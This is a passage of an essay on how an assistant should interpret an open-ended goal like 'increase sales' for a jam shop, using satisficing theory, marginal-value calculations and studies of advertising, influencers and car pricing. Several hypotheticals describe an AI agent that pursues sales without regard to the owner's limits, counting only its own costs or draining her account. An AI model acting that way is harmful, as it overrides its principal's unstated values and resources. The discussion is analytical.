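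The jam shop's set of requirements might be sales of at least 1,200 jars, profit of at least $3,600, no more than 45 hours of work a week for the owner, and no change to the recipe. On Simon's view, a scheme that sells 1,400 jars but takes 60 hours a week fails just as a scheme that sells 1,100 does. This suggests that the owner says "increase sales" and leaves out the rest because sales are the requirement the shop is currently failing. In a month with 1,250 sales and 60-hour weeks, the same owner would say "cut my hours".

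That explanation supports the bounded reading if the requirement on sales is a threshold, but it might not be. "As many jars as possible, in 45 hours a week and with the same recipe" also combines several requirements, and one of them has no upper limit. Simon's proposal is a way of describing goals, and only observing real owners and managers can show which kind of requirement they set.

### Limits without a sufficient amount

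Plans clearly limit means and resources, but it is much less clear that they also imply an amount that would be enough. Schmidtz supplies some evidence that they don't. He informally asked acquaintances about house-hunting, and reports, without giving numbers, that most would look for the best house they could find within limits such as a month, although they didn't think it irrational to stop at a satisfactory one. If shop owners think about sales in the same way, "increase sales" means something like "sell as many as you can on a $300 budget, and don't open on Sundays". That instruction rules out giving the jam away, but it sets no aspiration level.

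A larger plan implies an amount when it needs a definite quantity of something. Cariani describes a person who plans to feed a family of four for a weekend and intends to buy cheese for the pasta, but has no particular number of grams in mind. The pasta still determines roughly how much cheese is enough, so nobody who knew the plan would buy ten kilos. Similarly, covering a $600 rise in the rent takes 200 more jars at $3 a jar.

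Other plans include no such quantity. If the owner wants the extra income for retirement, every jar helps a little, and the assistant can't derive 1,200 or any other figure from that purpose. Schmidtz suspects that the more exactly people know what they are looking for, the more reason they have to stop at a satisfactory outcome. On that view, an owner who has calculated what she needs for the rent has more reason to stop than one who just feels that the shop could be doing better.

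Even when the goal is a definite amount, reaching it gives the assistant a reason to stop looking for customers, but not to turn them away. Schmidtz imagines a seller who receives two satisfactory offers for a house at the same time, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and who prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the lower offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the higher one is too. Likewise, if a hotel rings to order 50 jars at full price when sales have already reached 1,200 and the kitchen has room, the assistant should accept.

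### When the stated goal is the highest one

Schmidtz's argument works only for goals that serve a broader goal. People limit a narrow pursuit from the viewpoint of a broader one, and he recognizes nothing broader than making life as a whole go well, except perhaps moral obligation. A parent who tells a doctor to do everything possible for a sick child may not be serving any further purpose. Money and medical knowledge still limit what the doctor can do, but the parent has no larger plan for judging how much of the child's health would be enough.

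"Increase sales," like most instructions at work, is seldom anyone's highest goal. The exceptions are people such as founders who have made the company their life, and even they usually have another goal that matters as much. Schmidtz argues that ideals, spouses and children enrich a life only when a person values them for themselves, and that such goals tend not to be measurable on a common scale. His opening example is someone who must choose between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs them. The family limits what this person gives to the cause, but no amount of fighting counts as enough, and there may be no best compromise, so in the end the person has to pick.

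Sometimes even a single highest goal has no maximum. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of "EverBetter Wine". The wine improves so fast that it is always better to wait one more day, so someone who waited for the best day would never drink it. The sensible course is to choose a day, such as New Year's Eve, and drink it then. A shop owner who puts every dollar back into the business, because it will always be worth more next year, has a milder form of the same problem. To get some use out of the money, the shop owner has to stop reinvesting at some point, even though having more would still have been better.

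### What an employee can see

Bratman's lecturer and Schmidtz's house-hunter know what else they want, but an employee has to act on somebody else's plans. Smith and Cohen observe that a request is often for one subtask in the requester's plan, and the recipient may learn only about that subtask. The assistant in the jam shop can see that the kitchen is full, but can't see the owner's bank balance or a promise to be home for dinner.

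Large organizations separate people from the overall plan partly on purpose. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a summary of Simon's theory of organizations, explains that delegating goals to different units simplifies decisions for the people in them. A salesperson who had to study the company's debts before every phone call would have less time to make calls.

Division of labour is one reason to read a goal as a literal instruction to maximize. In a large food company, the finance department sets the lowest price and the factory announces when it can't take more orders. A sales manager there can tell the team to sell everything they can, and mean it, because other people will enforce the limits in the company's plan before the team does any damage. A small shop has no finance department, so an assistant who sold the same way could empty the shop's account before anyone noticed.

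There may also be no larger plan. *Ends and Means in Planning* takes it as given that organizations "do so little planning and rational decision-making" and that this needs explaining. An owner who says "increase sales" after a slow Tuesday may not have connected the idea to the rent or to anything else. In that case, the assistant can't find the limit by investigating, because nobody has set one. It can only notice conflicts as they arise and raise them with the owner.

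An agent working from someone else's plan is still responsible for noticing those conflicts. Millgram points out that people who give orders properly expect their subordinates to plan consistently, and that a battalion commander who fails to do so has made the same mistake as a person who mismanages their own affairs. An assistant who promises 300 jars by Saturday, when the kitchen can make 100, has planned badly whatever the owner's reasons for wanting more sales. The assistant can learn from such conflicts which sales not to make, but needs to hear about the rent to learn that another 200 jars would be enough.

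## When do diminishing returns and competing values tell us to stop?

Even an owner who is saving for retirement, with no set amount to reach, may want the assistant to stop at some point, because each additional jar takes money and time and may be worth less than the one before. Economists find that point by comparing what the next jar is worth with the money and time it takes.

### The value of the next jar

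Let V(x) be the value to the owner, in dollars, of selling *x* extra jars a month. It is the most she would pay to have those sales. Let *c* be the cost of selling one more jar, which includes the advertising, the assistant's time and anything else she gives up for it. Her net gain is

V(x) − cx

The slope of V, written V′(x), is roughly what one more jar adds. While V′(x) is greater than *c*, another jar leaves the owner better off, and once it is less than *c*, another jar leaves her worse off. If V′(x) falls steadily as sales grow, she should stop where

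V′(x) = c

An owner who stops there is still maximizing something, namely value minus cost, but she isn't maximizing sales.

Each additional jar can be worth less to the owner even if every jar sells at the same price. The first extra $600 pays the rent, the next few hundred might replace a broken oven, and after that the money goes into a savings account. Economists call this diminishing marginal value. Returns to effort can diminish separately. Once the people who like jam have heard of the shop, the assistant has to spend more to find each new customer, so *c* rises even if the owner values the thousandth jar as much as the first.

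### What happens when selling gets cheap

Suppose x extra jars are worth V(x) = 200√x dollars, a formula chosen only for illustration and unrelated to the shop's $3 margin. Its slope is 100/√x, so the 101st extra jar adds about $9.98 and the 401st adds just under $5. If each extra jar costs $5 to sell, the owner should stop at 400.

Now suppose an AI agent can sell jars at a cost to the owner of 10 cents each. Setting 100/√x equal to 0.10 gives 1,000,000 jars. The owner's preferences haven't changed, but the point where she should stop has moved from the output of a busy shop to that of a large factory.

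For another hypothetical owner, V(x) might be 4000(1 − e^(−x/200)), which rises quickly and then levels off just below $4,000. Its slope, 20e^(−x/200), equals c at x = 200 ln(20/c), so the stopping point is about 277 jars when c is $5 and about 1,060 when c is 10 cents.

| Cost of selling a jar | Stop with the square-root curve | Value reached | Stop with the levelling-off curve | Value reached |
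|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 400 jars | $4,000 | 277 jars | $3,000 |
| $0.10 | 1,000,000 jars | $200,000 | 1,060 jars | $3,980 |
| $0.01 | 100,000,000 jars | $2,000,000 | 1,520 jars | $3,998 |

Marginal value diminishes along both curves. With the square-root curve, halving the cost always quadruples the number of jars worth making, so the stopping point rises without limit as labour gets cheaper. With the levelling-off curve, each halving adds about 139 jars. This second curve shows *satiation*, the state in which further units add almost no value.

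The satiated owner's stopping point still moves, and 1,060 jars is nearly four times 277, but by then the exact stopping point makes little difference to her. All the jars beyond 1,060, however many the agent could sell, are worth $20 to her in total. If the cost fell to a cent and the agent still stopped at 1,060, she would lose about $13 compared with the ideal stop. When people say they have "enough", they ordinarily mean something close to this, that more would add little value. Herbert Simon's simplified payoff, which is 1 for any satisfactory outcome and 0 for the rest, is the extreme version, where the curve goes flat all at once.

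Diminishing marginal value on its own therefore only weakly supports the bounded reading. Nearly everyone values the next dollar less as they get richer, but where that leads an owner to stop depends on the cost of selling. With a human assistant and a cost of $5 a jar, one of the two owners stops at 400 jars and the other at 277. Both seem to have sold enough jam, and the difference between them becomes visible only when selling gets cheap.

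### The owner's evenings

So far, the only reason not to sell more has been a fixed cost per jar. But the owner also wants her evenings free. Suppose she tastes every batch herself, so making more jars leaves her fewer free evenings. Losing one evening a month hardly bothers her, but losing her last free one bothers her a lot. So the more jars she makes, the more she minds giving up time to make another.

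Say the cost is one cent times the number of extra jars already sold, so that the 100th jar costs her about $1 worth of evenings and the 400th about $4. With the square-root curve, she should now stop where

100/√x = c + 0.01x

At a cost of $5 a jar, the stopping point is about 203 jars. At 10 cents it is about 458, and if selling is free it is 464. Without the evenings, the same drop from $5 to 10 cents moved the stopping point to a million jars.

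The jam's quality could have the same effect. If bigger batches set less well, adding a thousandth jar also makes the other 999 slightly worse, so the damage grows faster than sales.

The stopping point depends on these costs rising. If each extra jar used 50 cents' worth of something the owner cared about, however many she sold, the total cost at the AI agent's price would be 60 cents a jar and she would stop at about 27,800 jars. That is well short of a million, but it isn't a level anyone would have had in mind when they said "increase sales".

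A competing value can also disappear. If the owner trusts a machine to do the tasting, she gets her evenings back and the stopping point jumps outwards again. A competing value also restrains an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Suppose the agent counts only its own 10 cents a jar and sells 2,000 extra jars. By its accounts, the owner is about $8,700 better off, but she is about $11,000 worse off once her evenings are included.

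### More sales, other things being equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), the computer scientists Wellman and Doyle defined goals in a way that allows for competing values. AI planning programs of the time treated a goal as a condition that a plan either meets or doesn't. Wellman and Doyle objected that this gives a program no way to choose between two plans that both meet the condition, or to decide what to do when no plan can meet it.

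One example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get the bananas quickly or after a long wait, the bananas might be good or bad, and the monkey might slip on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. So having this goal can't mean that the monkey prefers every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them.

Their proposal is that something is a goal if having it is at least as good as not having it, *other things being equal*. If *g* is the goal and *r* stands for everything else about the outcome, then for every possible *r*,

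(g, r) ≿ (not g, r)

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". Bananas plus a bruise must be at least as good as no bananas plus the same bruise. The definition doesn't compare bananas plus a bruise with no bananas and no bruise.

Wellman and Doyle point out that the idea extends to quantities, as long as more is preferred. An owner whose goal is higher sales thinks selling 1,200 jars is at least as good as selling 1,000 if her evenings, the recipe, the bank balance and everything else stay the same. Most people who say "increase sales" plausibly believe this, and it doesn't commit them to giving up anything for more sales.

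Other things are never equal for the assistant, because every way of selling another jar uses somebody's time or money. The goal alone doesn't settle the choice between 1,200 jars with no free evenings and 1,000 jars with all of them. Wellman and Doyle accept this, and note that achieving a goal can even leave the person worse off because of side effects. To choose, the assistant needs to know how strongly the owner prefers one thing to another, which the cent-per-jar figure for evenings supplied.

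Some preferences also reverse with the circumstances. In another of their examples, a person wants to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise, so wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, even though it looks like one to anyone who sees the person only on wet days. The person could build the condition into the goal or name the deeper goal, which is to stay dry. Similarly, an owner who wants more orders only while the kitchen can fill them could say "increase sales while the kitchen has room" or say that she wants more income.

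Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues later extended the original version in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013), letting one preference depend on another, as the raincoat depends on the rain. According to *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019), the original version can't express trade-offs or let a specific preference override a general one, and other extensions have added the strength of a preference and the rate at which someone would trade one thing for another.

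The definition requires only "at least as good", so it fits both the owner who gets almost nothing from jars beyond 1,060 and the owner who always wants more. It supports the bounded reading's claim about direction but doesn't settle the amount. It also undermines a common argument for the maximizing reading, because someone can sincerely agree that more sales are always better and still not want as many as possible, if they meant only "better, other things being equal".

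### How much advertising sells

Data can show how quickly the returns to effort fall, but not how much an owner values the result. Advertising is the best-studied case. Researchers usually measure its effect by elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent.

In *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) combined 538 estimates from 40 studies. The simple averages of the estimated effect were 0.09 in the short term and 0.14 in the long term. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this bias reduced the averages to 0.0008 and 0.03, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The long-term figure is based on only 42 estimates. Results varied with circumstances, from 0.003 to about 0.10, and internet advertising was the most effective medium.

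At an elasticity of 0.03, a shop that sells 1,000 jars and doubles its advertising will sell about 21 more. If the elasticity stayed the same at every level of spending, reaching 1,200 jars by advertising alone would take more than 430 times the original budget. At 0.10, it would take about six times. The curve isn't reliable so far outside the data, but an assistant who tries to increase sales only by buying more ads will probably use up the owner's budget long before sales reach any level she had in mind.

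A low elasticity doesn't prove that each advertisement sells less than the one before. The elasticity would also be low if every ad sold exactly five jars and the shop already sold thousands without any. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) provides better evidence, from 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. Firms buy most television slots in bulk and well ahead, so exactly when and where an ad runs depends partly on chance. The researchers used that variation to separate the effect of advertising from other influences on sales. The median elasticity was 0.014.

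They then compared the extra sales with the price of the ads. More than 80 percent of brands lost money on a given week's advertising, holding the other weeks constant. But a third of brands made money on their whole schedule compared with not advertising at all. At least 13 percent of brands must therefore have gained from advertising overall while losing money on the extra week, which is what diminishing returns produce. The main statistical model assumes a curve of roughly that shape, but the main results held when the researchers estimated the shape from the data.

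Most of these brands had gone past the point where V′(x) = c, at least if they wanted only profit. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may fear for their careers if somebody shows that their advertising doesn't pay, or may believe the inflated figures in earlier studies. Whatever the reason, people pursuing sales may not notice a sensible stopping point even when there is one.

### How much a follower is worth

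A follower count is rarely worth much in itself. A shop that sets the goal "get more followers" usually wants them because some will buy its products. In *Revenue Generation Through Influencer Marketing*, Beichert, Bayerl and colleagues (2024) measured how much followers buy. A European fashion company had given individual discount codes to influencers, who are paid to promote products on social media. The researchers used these codes to trace almost 1.9 million purchases to 2,808 sponsored Instagram posts.

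Influencers in the smallest quarter of cases had about 5,000 followers on average and brought in 26.5 euro cents per follower. Those in the largest quarter had about 161,000 followers and brought in 4.9 cents per follower. After the researchers controlled for many other differences, revenue per follower was proportional to the number of followers raised to the power −0.453. This implies that total revenue is proportional to the number of followers raised to roughly the power 0.547, so an account with twice as many followers brings in about 46 percent more. On the square-root curve from the jam illustration, doubling the jars adds about 41 percent to the value.

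Larger accounts also cost more. In a summary of the research, the American Marketing Association (2024) reports that the largest accounts brought in six times the revenue of the smallest at 18 times the cost.

Having more followers can even reduce the response to an influencer's posts. Wies, Bleier and Edeling (*Finding Goldilocks Influencers*, 2023) analysed 802 Instagram campaigns. They describe the response to a post as the number of people who see it multiplied by the chance that each reacts. A bigger following raises the number but lowers the chance, apparently because people feel less close to someone with millions of followers. In one of their experiments, Instagram users rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to engage with a post. The average was 4.24 when the influencer had 3,148 followers and 3.22 when she had 3.1 million.

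In the campaign data, an average influencer had about 179,000 followers, and 10 percent more followers meant 6.2 percent more likes. Overall engagement peaked at about 1.43 million followers. At 2.5 million, 10 percent more followers meant 314 fewer likes per post.

Both studies compare influencers with different numbers of followers, so they can't show what would happen to one account as it grew. They also measure sponsored posts, whereas a jam shop would mostly promote its own jam. But if the curves are even roughly right for the shop, each new follower adds something until the account reaches 1.43 million, which a local shop won't come near. An AI agent that could attract followers for almost nothing would therefore have a reason to continue for a very long time, unless the owner had all the customers she could serve.

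### When the next unit is worth more

The rule V′(x) = c gives the best stopping point only if each unit is worth less than the one before, but over some ranges each unit is worth more.

Fixed costs are the simplest reason. With the square-root curve and a cost of $5 a jar, an owner who stops at 400 jars gains $4,000 and spends $2,000. If the campaign also needs a $2,500 website before it can sell anything, she should still stop at 400 jars once she has paid for the site, but she would do better not to start. Wies and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated a $50,000 campaign in which each influencer cost $1,000 to manage, regardless of follower count. With very small accounts, management costs used up too much of the budget. The campaign got the most likes from accounts with 100,000 to 500,000 followers.

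Thresholds have a stronger effect. Suppose a supermarket will stock the jam only if the shop can deliver 3,000 jars a month. Expanding the kitchen's capacity from 1,300 jars to 2,900 does nothing to win that contract, and the last 100 jars of capacity are worth more than all the others together. An assistant who stopped expanding as soon as the next jar wasn't worth its cost would never reach 3,000. If the owner wants that contract, "increase sales" may mean "get us to 3,000", and an assistant who cautiously stops at 1,200 has misread her.

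Some products become more valuable to each user as more people use them. A messaging app with 10 users has 45 pairs of people who can talk to each other, and one with 20 users has 190, so its founder has good reason to want growth to speed up. Jam doesn't work like this, because a jar tastes the same however many other people buy it.

In a winner-take-all market, the best competitor gets nearly everything, so coming a close second is worth very little. Attention online is at least very uneven. *From Niche to Mainstream* (2025) counted how many different people commented on each post on six platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, and found that most posts drew only a few commenters while a small share drew far more. The rewards are large for posts in that small share, but the study doesn't show that more effort gets a post there.

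Increasing returns are a reason not to stop early, but they often run out. Once a shop has the 3,000 jars it needs to supply a supermarket, the next jar may be worth no more than any other. Once a messaging app includes everyone its users want to talk to, another stranger adds little. In a two-candidate election, a candidate who says "get me more votes" needs only one more than the opponent to win, and votes beyond that add little. But the campaign doesn't know the opponent's total until after the polls close, so it has a reason to keep looking for votes until then.

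## What is satisficing, and do people and firms really do it?

The owner could stop exactly where the next jar is worth what it costs to sell only if she knew how much she values sales she has never made. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed to a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do make such calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which people look for an outcome that is good enough and stop once they find one.

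### Satisfactory and unsatisfactory

In the theory Simon wanted to replace, a person lists every option, works out the possible outcomes of each, assigns every outcome a value, and picks the option with the highest value. In Simon's theory, a person assigns 1 to every satisfactory outcome and 0 to every other, then takes the first option they find that is sure to lead to a satisfactory outcome.

Satisficing saves an enormous amount of work. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate, for example, doesn't look for another. Simon estimated that looking 16 moves ahead in the middle of a game, eight for each side, would mean considering about 10²⁴ possible sequences. When he took two middle-game positions and looked only for a move that led to a clearly won game, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

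Simon's main example is a person selling a house who considers any price of at least $15,000 satisfactory. Simon acknowledges that although $16,000 and $25,000 are both very satisfactory, any sensible seller would prefer $25,000, so giving both a payoff of 1 seems to leave out something important.

He has two main replies. First, the seller may never face that choice, because offers often come one at a time. A seller offered $16,000 must then either accept it or wait for another offer that may not come. Second, the two-valued payoff may be a good approximation. If the value to the seller rises steeply with price up to about $15,000 and then flattens, treating all offers above $15,000 as equal loses very little.

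These replies describe different sellers. The first would love to have $25,000 but doesn't know how to get it. The second doesn't much care.

### Where does $15,000 come from?

In an appendix, Simon works out how a seller who knew the odds of every future offer would set the acceptable price. Each day, it should equal what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $21,000, and the seller has to sell by Wednesday. On Wednesday the seller must take whatever comes, which averages $16,000. Tuesday's acceptable price is therefore $16,000, and only the $21,000 offer meets it. That offer comes a third of the time, and otherwise the seller waits for Wednesday, so Monday's acceptable price is about $17,667.

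A seller who knows the odds of getting each offer can set an aspiration level every day and take the first offer that meets it, while still maximizing the expected price. Simon argued that real sellers don't know the odds. They start with a high price, see what people offer, and move the price up or down until somebody buys. He thought people find this "good enough" and can manage it in a wide range of situations.

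Someone who wants as much as possible can use an aspiration level as a shortcut, so seeing a seller accept $16,000 doesn't show whether the seller was doing that. Philosophers also dispute whether satisficing is rational in its own right.

### How the aspiration level moves

Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't, though he called this a vague principle. People can also respond to failure by considering more options. If neither posters nor a discount gets the jam shop to 1,200 jars, the owner can settle for 1,150 or think of selling to cafés. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin. Many tried to invent other options instead of choosing from the ones he gave them.

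Richard Cyert and James March made the principle more exact in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They proposed that a firm's goal for the next period depends on its current goal, its own recent results and the results of comparable firms. They also thought that firms search for new ways of doing things mainly when they are missing a goal. With weights chosen for illustration, the rule is

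next goal = 0.5 × current goal + 0.3 × own sales + 0.2 × rival's sales

Suppose the jam shop starts with a goal of 1,200 jars and a rival in the next town sells 1,300 every month.

| Month | Goal | Own sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,100 | Missed |
| 2 | 1,190 | 1,250 | Met |
| 3 | 1,230 | 1,300 | Met |

In the first month, the shop's own shortfall lowers the goal by 30 jars, but the rival's success raises it by 20. By the fourth month the goal is 1,265, so sales of 1,250, which pleased the owner in month two, would now disappoint her. If both shops keep selling 1,300 jars, the goal climbs towards 1,300 and levels off.

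The economist Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory deals with people who have several goals and no way of converting one into another. Suppose the owner wants 1,200 jars and 12 free evenings a month but can't say how many jars an evening is worth. The theory describes how she can choose without knowing this. If she can meet both goals, she raises the more urgent one by a fixed step, perhaps to 1,250 jars, and checks whether the new combination is possible. If it isn't, she tries raising the other goal. She stops when she can't raise either one without lowering the other. If she can't meet both original goals, she lowers whichever one she has decided to give way on first.

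Someone who uses these rules has an aspiration level at any given moment, as the bounded reading requires. But an assistant who learned in January that 1,200 jars was enough can't rely on that figure in June.

### Watching people search

Simon based his account on what he called casual empiricism and left others the difficult task of finding out how often people satisfice. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) note in *Simon's bounded rationality* that what counts as satisficing depends so much on context that it may be unclear what evidence would refute the theory.

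Someone who buys the third of ten jackets may have tried on all ten and liked that one best, or may have stopped at the first that would do. Researchers can't tell which from the purchase alone. Dean (2017), in a set of lecture slides titled *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, lists two predictions of the model that they can test if they also observe the search. People should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at all of them. The better their best option so far, the less likely they should be to keep searching.

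Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, observed part of the search by showing students lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. The best amount was in plain view, but finding it took work. Students could change their selection at any time within two minutes, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment they didn't know in advance. This gave them a reason to select the best amount they had found so far, which let the researchers follow their progress. The data cover 1,066 lists and 76 students.

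Of these students, 68 mostly moved from lower amounts to higher ones, which suggests that they worked out one sum at a time. For each kind of list, the researchers estimated a dollar level below which this group kept searching and above which they stopped. The level was $9.54 for 10 options and $15.54 for 40 with simple sums, and $6.36 and $10.84 with complicated ones. Using the same level for everyone fitted some students very badly, but it correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78 percent with complicated ones, compared with 50 percent if students had decided at random.

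The students didn't seem to be working to a time limit. Those who found a high amount straight away stopped quickly, while those who changed their selection most often took longest. By contrast, most of Schmidtz's acquaintances would spend a fixed period looking for the best house they could find.

Caplin and colleagues also considered whether the students were simply searching in the best possible way. An ideal searcher stops at a fixed level too, namely the one at which the expected gain from working out another sum equals the cost of the effort. For the spread of amounts in this experiment, a person who cares only about expected money and effort should stop at approximately

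level = 4 × ln(4 / cost)

where both figures are in dollars. If working out a sum costs 40 cents' worth of effort, the level is about $9.21. If it costs 10 cents, the level is about $14.76.

The number of options doesn't appear in the formula, because working out one more sum is worth just as much whether nine others remain or 39. But students stopped at higher amounts when the list was longer, both in this experiment and in an ordinary version that paid them only for their final choice. In the ordinary version, with simple sums, the estimated stopping levels were $10.05 for 10 options and $16.38 for 40. Those levels would be ideal only if the effort of each sum cost students about 32 cents on the short list and 7 cents on the long one, but the sums were equally hard. In the main experiment, an ideal searcher would also have become less demanding as time ran out, because later changes were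 less likely to affect the payment, but the researchers found no sign that students did this. They suggest that the students used a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many situations, as Simon had proposed.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements while they chose between options under time pressure, and found that the participants' rule for when to stop searching combined features of satisficing and ideal search.

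The students who stopped at $16 still wanted more money, though. Presumably all of them would have taken $35, the largest possible amount, if somebody had pointed to it. They stopped because the arithmetic was tedious. This is good evidence that people stop searching at a threshold, but little evidence about whether they want only a limited amount of what they are searching for.

### Used cars

Students in laboratory experiments play for small sums, so we also need evidence on whether businesses use aspiration levels. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed two BMW models on a large German website for 15 months. They compared each car with others that matched it on 27 advertised features, including rounded mileage, and traced the full price history of 16,356 cars from 628 dealers.

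Most dealers did roughly what Simon's house-seller does. They started near the middle of the price range for matching cars, waited, and then cut the price if the car hadn't sold. About 51 percent waited the same length of time before each cut, 24 days on average. Another 27 percent waited less time before each successive cut, typically 47 days, then 40, then 37. A further 19 percent set one price and never changed it, and 3 percent fitted no pattern.

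Among dealers who changed their prices, the average change was a cut of 3.4 percent. At that rate, a car listed at €25,000 would cost €24,150 after the first wait and about €23,330 after the second. Because dealers cut each car's price on its own schedule, two nearly identical cars at the same dealership could have quite different prices. For 14 percent of cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day.

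The researchers also interviewed 55 dealers. Of these, 88 percent said they considered changing a price after a fixed interval, and only 6 percent said they did so when the market or their costs changed. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of the website data.

Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97 percent of dealers used an aspiration-level rule. They count the 19 percent who never changed a price as using the simplest version of the rule. A fixed price sets a level that a buyer must meet, but many other theories would also predict fixed prices, so the evidence is strongest for the 78 percent who lowered prices in steps.

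The researchers also estimate that the rule earned dealers an average profit of 18 percent per car, compared with 7 percent if they had randomized their prices in line with a standard economic model of such markets. To get these figures, they assumed that each car sold at its last advertised price and estimated the most that buyers would pay. Even so, the result supports the idea that a simple rule can do better than a sophisticated one when the seller knows little about demand.

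Nearly all these dealers satisficed in how they chose a price, but they did it to find the highest price anybody would pay. A dealer who lists a car at €25,000 has an aspiration level of €25,000, but hasn't decided that this is all the money the business needs.

### People who want the best

In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire for identifying people who say they don't settle for good enough. It contains 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best", and people rate how much they agree with each. Schwartz called high scorers "maximizers" and low scorers "satisficers". Across seven samples, people with higher scores tended to be less happy, less satisfied with life and more prone to regret.

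The questionnaire suggests that many people approach ordinary choices in a way Simon's theory doesn't describe, but critics soon questioned what it measures. Its statements cover high standards, looking for alternatives (such as checking other radio stations while listening to a decent one), and difficulty making decisions (such as struggling to choose a present for a friend). Someone can struggle to choose a present without wanting the best one possible. In 2008 Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse wrote a new scale that focused on wanting the best. Scores on it had no clear relationship with life satisfaction, so the unhappiness in the earlier results may have come from indecision.

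Neither scale provides a count of maximizers, because agreement is a matter of degree and researchers have to choose a cutoff. The statements also concern a person's own choices, most of them small, and may not reflect what that person wants for a business. A shop owner who tries every radio station before settling on one may be perfectly happy with 1,200 jars of jam a month.

The criticism weakens the link between maximizing and unhappiness more than it weakens the claim that some people habitually look for the best option. An assistant to such a person should take "increase sales" more literally than other assistants should, at least if the person also looks for the best option in business.

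### Choosing with a target nobody has reached

Both the students and the dealers usually found something that met their aspiration level eventually. A shop that aims to "increase sales" hasn't reached its level yet. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) model how a target can guide choices before it is met.

Their chooser has several options, each of which succeeds with some unknown probability, and learns by trying them. The value of an option is

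value = share of past trials × (average result − aspiration level)

and the chooser always picks the option with the highest value. Suppose the assistant has been visiting businesses to sell jam. Eighty visits to cafés produced orders 40 percent of the time, and 20 visits to gift shops produced orders 30 percent of the time. What the assistant does next depends on the success rate that would be satisfactory:

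| Aspiration level | Value of cafés | Value of gift shops | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.2 × −0.05 = −0.01 | Café |
| 50 percent | 0.8 × −0.10 = −0.08 | 0.2 × −0.20 = −0.04 | Gift shop |

With a target of 35 percent, the cafés are good enough and the assistant sticks with them. If the target is 50 percent and the record of visits is the same, neither the cafés nor the gift shops are good enough, and the assistant tries the gift shops because there is less evidence against them. A maximizer might also try the gift shops, to find out whether they are better than they look, but it wouldn't change its choice just because the target changed.

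Some animals behave similarly. Shinriki and colleagues cite studies in which animals that expected to find less food than they needed tended to prefer unpredictable food sources, while those that expected enough tended to prefer reliable ones.

The model also makes an unusual prediction about options that the chooser has given up. The same formula can be rearranged to give an estimate of how good each option is:

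estimate = share × average result + (1 − share) × aspiration level

If the assistant stops visiting gift shops, it still remembers the old visits, but they count for less as café visits accumulate. The estimate therefore drifts away from the 30 percent on record and back towards the aspiration level. This means that raising only the target should also raise the value the chooser places on abandoned options. Shinriki and colleagues suggest testing this in animals by changing how much food the animals need, but they haven't yet compared the model with real behaviour.

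If no option can reach the target, the chooser never settles on one. The researchers simulated choices between eight options with a target of succeeding every time. The chooser's losses, compared with always picking the best option, kept growing at a steady rate. A version that lowered its target based on experience lost less. An owner who demands an impossible level of sales might therefore get an assistant who keeps abandoning the best available method to try worse ones.

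Maximization is a special case of the model. If the aspiration level lies between the best option and the second best, only the best option meets it, so satisficing and maximizing lead to the same choice. But someone outside the model always has to supply the level. The model describes what an assistant might do with a target of 1,200 jars, but not what an assistant might do after hearing only "increase sales".

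### A way of choosing or the meaning of a request

Software engineers have applied Simon's word to goals. Customers want a program to be "secure" or "easy to use", but nobody can say exactly when it becomes so. Since the early 1990s, some engineers have called these *soft goals*. They count a soft goal as *satisficed*, rather than fulfilled, when there is enough evidence in its favour and little against it. "Easy to use" therefore has a sufficient level, even though no number marks it. A shop owner who says "increase sales" could have a similarly vague level in mind, and might recognize it only when the shop reaches it.

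Simon used the idea of satisficing to describe how people choose, and so does the more than 60 years of research that Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) survey in *Satisficing*. The bounded reading is about what someone is asking for. Satisficing and bounded goals can each occur without the other. The car dealers used aspiration levels to get the highest price they could, while an owner who wants exactly 200 more jars a month could ask an assistant to compare every possible way of selling them and pick the cheapest.

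Simon's two replies about the house show why it is hard to infer what people want from what they have accepted. Suppose the seller hires an estate agent and asks for "a good price", having sold an earlier house to the first person who offered more than $15,000. If the seller accepted that offer because no better one was in sight, an agent who knows every buyer in town should look for $25,000. But if another $9,000 would have made little difference to the seller, $16,000 is enough now too. Similarly, if an owner has always stopped at about 1,200 jars only because she ran out of ways to look for more sales, she no longer has that reason to stop once an AI agent can search with little effort.

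## Does effort fall once a target is met?

Suppose the owner of the jam shop asks the assistant to sell 1,200 jars a month, and the assistant has sold that many by the 24th. If people usually ease off at that point, it would suggest that they treat reaching a target as enough. Researchers have looked for a drop in effort among runners, chess players, taxi drivers and students. The drops they have found are mostly small, and it is often unclear whether people had stopped wanting more or had only become less willing to work for it.

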